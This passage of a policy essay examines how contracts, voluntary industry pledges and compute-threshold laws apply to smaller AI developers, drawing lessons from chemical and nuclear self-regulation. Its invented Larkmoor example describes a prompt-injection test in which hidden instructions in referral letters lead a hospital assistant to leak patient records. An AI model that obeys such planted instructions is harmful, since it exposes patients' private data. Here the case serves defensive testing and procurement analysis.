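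The second is notice of incidents. The contract needs a deadline for reporting them, such as 72 hours, and a definition that includes near misses. Without that definition, the company can decide that a leak it caught in time was not an incident.

The third is retesting after each model change, including a new model from the supplier, further training, new instructions and new permissions, since any of these can change how the product behaves. The company should give notice before the change and, where possible, let the buyer stay on the old version until the tests are finished. Brundage and colleagues (2026) suggest that audit findings should expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold, and a contract can apply the same rule to test results.

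A small company may be unable to pay damages, so a buyer is safer holding back part of the price than relying on them. The buyer is also safer keeping the right to suspend use of the product or leave without a fee. An investor can pay in instalments that depend on completed tests. A regulator can't negotiate a contract, but it can sometimes put similar terms into an approval or a settlement.

### One company taken through the six steps

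Larkmoor is an invented company with 40 employees. Its assistant reads doctors' referral letters, books appointments and sends messages to patients. A hospital group is considering a contract worth $300,000 a year.

Larkmoor is an application company, and its supplier has published safety tests of the model. The hospital identifies two serious dangers. The assistant could treat an urgent referral as routine and delay someone's cancer treatment, or an attacker could hide instructions in a letter that make the assistant send patients' records to an outsider.

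Larkmoor's website and draft contract contain nine promises about safety. Outsiders check two of them, one through ISO/IEC 42001 certification and the other through a yearly security test, but the certificate covers only an older product that transcribes dictation. The contract's only penalty is a refund if the service goes offline, which has nothing to do with patients' safety.

The documents show that outsiders red-teamed version 2.3 for five days and finished on 3 March. Larkmoor completed version 2.4 on 9 March and launched it on 12 March. The new version added the ability to send messages, so nobody outside the company had tested the feature that worries the hospital most.

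Larkmoor's head of engineering can stop a launch, and emails from last autumn confirm that she postponed one by two weeks. However, the founder can overrule her without telling anyone. The company has $4.2 million and loses $600,000 a month, so it will run out of money in seven months. It will have to start raising more almost immediately, and having a hospital group as a customer would help.

The hospital hires its own tester. The assistant correctly handles all 300 past letters that doctors had marked urgent, which supports a failure rate below 1%. The hospital gets 500 urgent referrals a month, so the assistant could still make almost five mistakes a month. The tester also writes 600 different letters containing hidden instructions, and nine of them make the assistant send out a patient's details. At that 1.5% rate, an attacker who sent 50 such letters would have about a 53% chance of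 at least one success.

The hospital decides to buy the product with message-sending switched off and a nurse checking every referral that the assistant labels as routine. It holds back $75,000 of the first year's price until Larkmoor restricts messages to addresses already in the patient's record and passes a test with 600 new malicious letters. The address restriction matters more than the test because it limits where messages can go even when an attacker fools the model.

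The contract also lets the hospital audit Larkmoor and requires notice of incidents within 72 hours and a retest after every model change. If the founder overrules the head of engineering, Larkmoor must tell the hospital before the launch. These terms bind anyone who buys Larkmoor. The founder accepts them because he wants to show investors the contract. If he had refused to switch off message-sending or to allow retests, the hospital should have turned the product down.

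## Bringing smaller companies into voluntary agreements

Few buyers have time to examine every supplier as thoroughly as the hospital examined Larkmoor. An agreement covering many smaller developers at once would spread the work, so an obvious proposal is to invite them to sign the pledges that large companies have already made. The main obstacle is free-riding, in which a company benefits from the good reputation of a group's safety efforts without contributing to them.

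Imagine 100 companies of equal size that sell AI assistants to hospitals. If one of them causes a scandal, hospitals buy less from all of them, and each loses $1 million. Safety tests cost a company $100,000 and cut its chance of causing a scandal by one percentage point. One company's tests therefore reduce the group's expected losses by $1 million, but its own by only $10,000, so it skips them. If all 100 ran the tests, each would spend $100,000 and avoid $1 million in expected losses.

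A company with a third of the sales would save about $330,000 by testing, and would test whether or not anyone else did. Small companies therefore lack one reason that large ones have to join a safety pledge. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes written by trade associations, notes that firms can get many of an association's benefits without joining it.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

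The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body for chemical companies, started Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. For example, the codes required companies to keep reducing waste, but each company chose its own target. Companies also assessed their own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

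King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the programme's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the pollution reports that US factories must file with the government. The reports covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities.

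The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much pollution a facility of a given size and product type would normally release. A facility that released more than this counted as dirty for its type, and a firm's score was the average for its facilities.

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, as the free-riding argument predicts. Firms that polluted more than others of their type were also more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that membership did not help than that it did harm.

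Pollution across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after Responsible Care began, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their pollution more carefully than non-members, which would make members look dirtier at the start.

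Later research gives a more mixed picture. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their separate study the same year found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an accident can close the company's plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary code might do more to stop an AI assistant from losing customers' files than to stop criminals from using it against other people.

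### Which firms join

A firm with a poor record has a particular reason to join a voluntary agreement, because membership makes it look like everyone else. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes this problem from free-riding and adds a third, that firms may stop trying once they join.

Expelling members that break the rules seems to help voluntary programmes attract less polluting firms. Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003 and found that more polluting firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, while the forest-products industry's programme attracted less polluting ones. The forest-products association had expelled companies that broke its rules.

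The chemical industry eventually tightened its own scheme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders now verified a new mandatory security programme. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later praised the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing.

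### Inspection at nuclear power plants

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant is a member. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes engineers from other companies' plants, who watch the staff at work and can recognise bad habits that a general auditor would miss.

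INPO grades the plant and reports privately to the company's chief executive. The chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, so a poor grade is embarrassing. It is also expensive, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to close. An operator that ignores INPO therefore risks a government shutdown as well as the disapproval of its colleagues.

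The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction INPO caused. But INPO had the outside inspections and penalties that Responsible Care lacked at first, and King and Lenox suggest these may be necessary for an industry to regulate itself.

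Two of INPO's advantages would be hard to copy. It had only a few dozen companies to inspect, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that paused for repairs did not lose customers to a rival. There are hundreds of smaller AI developers, and many compete directly.

### The AI agreements that exist

The Frontier Model Forum, the association whose six members scored best on the 2023 White House commitments, is selective about which companies it admits. According to the forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and will help fund the forum for at least three years. The company's safety reviews must also be able to delay or suspend a launch, which the 2023 commitments did not require.

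Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model trainer could therefore be almost a year behind the leaders and still qualify, but most model adapters and application companies probably could not. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists representatives of the same six large companies. The entry rules should keep out companies that only want to join to hide a poor record, but they also keep out most smaller developers.

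The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, attracted many more small companies. More than two dozen companies had signed by August. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, but most were smaller, such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Mistral and Writer. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed.

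Signing the code gives a company a simpler way to show that it is meeting duties it has under the EU's AI Act whether or not it signs. This is a strong reason to sign, but small signers have promised less safety work than their number suggests. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, and most of the small signers do not make one.

Smaller developers also made up most of the companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI with seven smaller companies: Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral, Sakana AI and Synthesia. It says others may still endorse the declaration. The Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists three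 more governments but omits Sakana AI.

The signers accepted that each company's responsibility depends on its role. However, the specific promises are for developers of frontier models, who agreed to:

- disclose what their models can do, along with their limits and known risks;
- support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use;
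- work on clear internal governance with independent oversight.

Synthesia, which makes videos with AI presenters, could sign the declaration without learning what it should test before its next launch. The signers promised only to acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, which is the main worry about some companies that adapt models. Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signers set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak.

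The White House does not appear to have announced any way for other companies to join the 2026 Accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but such a standard would need an entry procedure before other companies could join.

Getting hundreds of organisations to join an initiative is fairly easy. The White House (2025) organised a pledge on AI education that began with more than 60 signers. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops shared technical standards for AI agents, reached 305 members in under a year. Its members get standards that help their products work together. A safety pledge needs to offer something comparable, such as easier sales to hospitals, or small companies will have little reason to accept its burdens.

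### A pledge for an application company

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, aimed at particular kinds of company, and publicly verifiable. Larkmoor, the hypothetical company whose assistant reads referral letters, illustrates what such commitments would mean for an application company.

A precise commitment states its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that the goal was met. The 2023 promise to red-team models does neither for a company like Larkmoor. Larkmoor could instead promise that an outside tester will spend at least five days trying to make the final version of each release reveal a patient's details, and that it will not launch while any of those attacks works. The evidence would be a dated report that names the version tested.

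A commitment for application companies such as Larkmoor would leave out the promise to protect model weights, since Larkmoor has no weights to protect. Its pledge should cover what it controls, including which records the assistant can open and whether the assistant can send messages. Larkmoor could also promise every customer the retests and prompt incident notices that its contract gives the hospital. A company that is both a model adapter and an application company, such as Perplexity, would need to sign both sets of promises.

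Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing so that the public can check on it. Larkmoor's could fit on one page, listing every release, the date its tests finished, who ran them, how many serious faults they found and whether the launch date changed. It need not describe any attack in enough detail to help a criminal. The first report should also cover the six months before Larkmoor signed, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the pledge made a difference.

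Experience in the chemical and nuclear power industries suggests two additions. A company should have to pass its first outside test before it can advertise its membership, so that a bad company can't improve its reputation just by signing. It should also lose its membership if it releases a system with a known serious fault or refuses a test. King and Lenox would leave the judging to well-informed outsiders, since a company's competitors may be too lenient or too harsh.

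### Help with the cost of testing

Governments and industry groups could make joining cheaper by sharing tests. The signers of the Paris Call agreed to create a public collection that could include red-teaming methods and testing tools. Britain's AI Security Institute already gives away Inspect, its software for running tests on models. If writing 600 malicious letters like those in the Larkmoor example cost $60,000 and 50 companies split the cost, each would pay $1,200.

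A public test loses value once companies can train their products to pass it, so the organisers would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Each company would also have to add tests for its own product, because test letters written for hospitals would reveal little about software for banks.

Government testers have mostly focused on the strongest models, but public bodies have also helped smaller companies. In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations using AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The US government funds free, confidential workplace safety visits to small businesses. The visiting experts do not issue fines, but the business must correct any serious danger they find. A similar service for AI could encourage companies to ask for help before they know how serious their products' problems are.

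Subsidies need not be very expensive. A government that paid half the cost of a $40,000 test for each of 500 companies would spend $10 million a year. It could require each company to test the final version and fix serious faults before launching, and could refuse to pay for a certificate that covers only procedures.

Free tests would not be enough for the start-up in the earlier example, because nearly all of its owners' loss came from the three-month delay. If that loss grows steadily, each week of waiting costs them about $2.3 million. The tests saved the owners $3 million, so they would wait one week for free tests but not two. Such a company would gain far more from having testers and tools ready the day it finishes its product than from a grant. This assumes that a week of testing could reduce the danger as much as three months would, which may be realistic for an appointment assistant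 but probably isn't for a powerful new model.

### Rules written by large competitors

Large companies can write a safety agreement that mainly burdens their smaller rivals. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales and 10% for one with $2 million. The Frontier Model Forum's members fund it and sit on its board, so a smaller developer has no vote on what it recommends.

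Suspicion of the large companies' motives grew in September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, Yildirim (2026) reported that the companies' worries about competition law had made many people doubt them. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from that law so they can slow development together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

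Agreements between rivals to delay products carry legal risk, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell, and a delay can look like such a limit. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down. King and Lenox note that competition law also often restricts how far an industry association can punish its members, which may be one reason Responsible Care was so gentle.

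Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests. US law limits the damages standards bodies can owe if they notify the government of their work in advance. Sharing a safety test, such as one for leaks of medical records, is also much safer legally than agreeing on a launch date. A rule that no company launches before passing a common test falls between the two, so its organisers should get legal advice and let each company choose its own launch date once it has passed.

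Public supervision would partly answer both objections. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the companies' plan to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

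FINRA reserves seats on its board for small firms, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviews its rules. FINRA can also fine or expel brokers. These penalties work because the law requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong to FINRA. An AI body without that legal backing could also reserve seats for small developers and have its rules reviewed independently, but a developer that disliked the rules could refuse to join and keep selling its products.

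## Laws that apply above a threshold of computing power, revenue or spending

Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law binds every company it covers. Lawmakers have mostly decided which AI developers to cover by setting thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue and, in one federal bill, its spending on AI. Most smaller developers fall below these thresholds, as California's legislature intended.

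Engineers measure training computation in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For a language model, a good estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's main threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American threshold of 10²⁶.

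If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. A company therefore needs a lot of money to cross either threshold through its own training.

| Law | Lines | Duties above the lowest line | Further duties above higher lines | Largest fines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million yearly revenue | Short report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force since January 2026 |
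| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Same, plus registration with the state | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as New York | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Same as New York | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | About 10²³ operations; 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | Risk tests, incident reports, security | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
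| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations; two higher tiers set by revenue and spending | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | Framework, registration, yearly audit; licensed verifier for the top tier | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | A bill, introduced July 2026 |

### The three state laws

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates', in the previous calendar year.

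Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report on each new model. If the developer's revenue is below $500 million, the report need not cover safety tests, only contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Only large frontier developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. They must also publish and follow a safety framework.

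California's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under the statute. Safety staff can sue a frontier developer of any size that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. This right to sue may be the most useful part of the statute where smaller companies are concerned.

The legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also recognised that these companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that California might then need another law.

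An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

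The final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets an office in the state's financial regulator make rules. The office can consider further reporting requirements, so smaller frontier developers may eventually have to disclose more in New York than in California.

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Only large frontier developers need one. Under the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can have no financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. A 2025 California Assembly committee analysis describes a similar proposal for audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but California's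 final law left it out.

Even for large developers, the fines are small compared with the money at stake in a launch. The owners in the earlier example expected to gain $28 million by releasing before they finished their tests, so a single $1 million fine would leave them $27 million ahead.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must keep technical documents, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

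The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including by attacking it. This threshold is more flexible than the American ones, because a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below it after considering the model's abilities and number of users.

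A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and few companies that adapt models use close to that much.

The EU AI Act calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, and for most breaches it caps their fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. But a separate article covers fines for providers of general-purpose models. It sets the maximum at the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, with no exception for small companies. A start-up with €10 million in turnover could in theory be fined more than a year's sales, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

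The main change for these developers in 2026 came on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU lawmakers also negotiated amendments to the Act in 2026. The Commission had mainly proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses and extending small-firm relief to somewhat larger companies, and its proposal did not change the 10²⁵ threshold.

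### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill is H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. There are two higher tiers, and a company has to pass both money tests to enter either:

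- A large frontier developer had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.
- A very large frontier developer had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the same period.

The revenue threshold for the large tier is low, about $17 million a year on average, so it mainly excludes companies that sell almost nothing, however much they spend.

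Unlike the state laws, the bill allows fines against frontier developers in every tier, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that released a model without the required report and left it missing for 90 days could owe $90 million. However, the report only has to include risk assessments that the developer carried out under its safety framework. Developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework, so a company could publish its report on time without having finished any safety tests.

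The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones 90 days each. Violating an order could bring fines of $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

The bill could weaken protection from companies below its threshold. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. For this purpose, "artificial intelligence developer" includes any company that trains or owns a model, whatever its size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. But a state would probably also be unable to require incident reports from a company training a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and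 the federal bill wouldn't require them.

States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered an earlier federal draft the best framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it limited state law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the earlier draft's requirements closely followed the three state laws.

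### Four companies under the five laws

Four invented companies illustrate how the thresholds apply. The first is a lab with no revenue that has spent $1.5 billion in three years and is about to release, free of charge, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The second has $80 million in yearly revenue and has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The third has used 10²³ operations to retrain Llama 3.1 405B. The fourth offers a companion chatbot that has 20 million users and runs on another company's model. All four operate in every place the laws cover.

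| Law | Lab with no revenue | Model trainer | Model adapter | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Short report and incident reports, but no fines | None | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | None | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act | All systemic-risk duties | All systemic-risk duties | No model duties | No model duties |
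| FRONTIER Act | Report and incident reports, daily fines, emergency orders | None | None | None |

None of the five applies to the chatbot company, although its product is the most like Character.AI's. Laws with thresholds of this kind are meant to address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not a child's dependence on a chatbot. Other laws protect the company's users regardless of its size.

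The adapter is not covered because the definitions mostly depend on how much computation a company has used itself. The California and New York definitions are explicit about this. The wording in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act is looser, and an adapter that retrained a model above 10²⁶ operations might need a lawyer's opinion on whether it is covered. None of these laws would require this adapter to check whether its 10²³ operations had removed the model's original safeguards.

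The lab with no revenue used more than five times as much computation to train its model as Llama 3.1 405B required, and the training run alone would cost about $280 million at the rates above. The three states nevertheless exempt the lab from frameworks, audits and fines because it has sold nothing. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but a lab can also use investors' money. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without revenue, though it hasn't disclosed whether any of its training runs passed 10²⁶ operations.

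New York's abandoned spending test would have covered this lab. The FRONTIER Act's large tier would also cover it if a lab had to meet only one of the tier's two financial tests, because $1.5 billion in spending would then be enough. Under the Act as written, the lab would stay in the lowest tier until it had earned $50 million.

State revenue tests also respond to growth with a delay. A developer with $300 million in revenue in 2026 is not "large" in 2027, even if its 2027 revenue is $3 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's status is recalculated each month.

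### The dispute over a line at 10²⁵

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked it the next day in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said the bill set its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ operations. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

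Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks noted that leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. He argued that rich laboratories could afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

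Safety advocates, by contrast, attacked Anthropic's draft bill as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and evaluators could register without meeting any licensing standard. Bullock feared that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that limits state laws.

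Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, explained that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but objects that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that the draft's weak terms were therefore a bad sign.

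Sacks is right that 10²⁵ is far from the frontier. His prediction about most of Silicon Valley is harder to defend, because application companies train no general-purpose models and most companies that adapt existing models use far less computation. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10²⁵, from 12 developers. The number of models has surely grown since then and will keep growing as chips get cheaper. A badly written definition could put many more models above the threshold by counting the original developer's computation against everyone who adapts its model, but California's wording avoids this.

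The argument for a low threshold is that reaching the same abilities takes less and less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a dangerous ability that first appears at 10²⁶ operations would be achievable with 10²⁵ about 27 months later. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving puts the delay between 17 and 47 months.

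Much of the disagreement is therefore about the purpose of the threshold. If lawmakers want to supervise only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as the frontier advances, but if they want to supervise any model that can help kill 50 people, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by the amount of harm, which favours lowering the thresholds over time, yet it lets officials only raise them. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend any updates by 1 January 2027, and the department could propose raising or lowering the threshold.

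### What compliance costs

A low line need not be expensive if the duties attached to it are light. An engineer could probably write California's basic report in a day or two. The full European duties for systemic risk, with repeated testing and a security programme, cost far more. Suppose they cost a developer $1 million a year, whatever its size. At the computing prices used earlier, this compares with the cost of one training run as follows:

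| Operations in the training run | Cost of computing | Compliance cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | $140,000 | About 700% |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | 7% |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | 0.7% |
| 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | 0.07% |

These shares overstate the burden, because a developer also pays for staff, failed experiments and running the finished model. But the pattern supports Sacks's point that a fixed cost burdens small companies most. For the hypothetical company that trains models, $1 million is 1.25% of revenue.

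Most published estimates of compliance costs for small firms concern other rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a quality-management system for a high-risk AI product would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, used the study to argue that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000, or 4% of turnover. Some of the study's researchers replied that this was misleading, because many companies would already have such a system or would not need one.

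Europe's privacy law offers some evidence that rules can help large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used when the law took effect in 2018. Use of these suppliers fell by 15% within a week. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising.

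The state AI laws should do less to favour incumbents, because their expensive duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. A small company gains an advantage if it can skip an audit that its larger rivals must pay for. The criticism that regulation favours incumbents applies much more to a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations with heavy duties.

Delaying a release could cost a small developer more than hiring compliance staff would. In the earlier example, the tests cost $1 million, but waiting for them cost the owners $30 million. If that loss comes from a rival launching first, a law that makes the rival finish its tests too would remove part of it. This works only if the rival is also above the threshold, which is a reason to put close competitors under the same rule.

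### Whether computation still tracks danger

DeepSeek's R1 was a strong model, but its training used too little computing power to reach even a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek built it on V3, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of those numbers by six gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training V3, and the extra training that produced R1 added comparatively little. The US government's tests found weak safeguards in a later version, R1-0528.

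Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them, so the smaller model gains abilities without repeating the work that went into the strong one. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most generated by its R1 model, to retrain Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The retrained model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and programming.

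If each example had 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a sixty-thousandth of the American threshold. Adding Alibaba's original training brings the total to only about 3.5 × 10²⁴. Under the EU Act's introductory text, computation used to generate training data counts, which narrows the gap slightly, but the much larger computation used to train the stronger model does not.

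New York's earlier text defined distillation, but the 2026 version does not. The FRONTIER Act deals with distillation only in emergency orders, which would normally extend to modified versions of a suspended model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

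The thresholds in the table also leave out the computation used to run a model after training. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 3% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and an attacker can tell which ones work, 100 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. That takes 100 times as much computation as a single attempt but adds nothing to the training total. Running a model for longer on one problem can have a similar effect. The laws do count reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches many models to use that extra time well.

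Training computation is still a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it's harder to manipulate than a test score. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use it as a first filter to pick models for closer examination, not as the only measure of risk. Regulators also need a way to cover models the filter misses, such as the Commission's power to designate them. The American laws have no equivalent, so a small developer whose dangerous model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can stay outside them even if officials know about the danger.

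### The first year of SB 53

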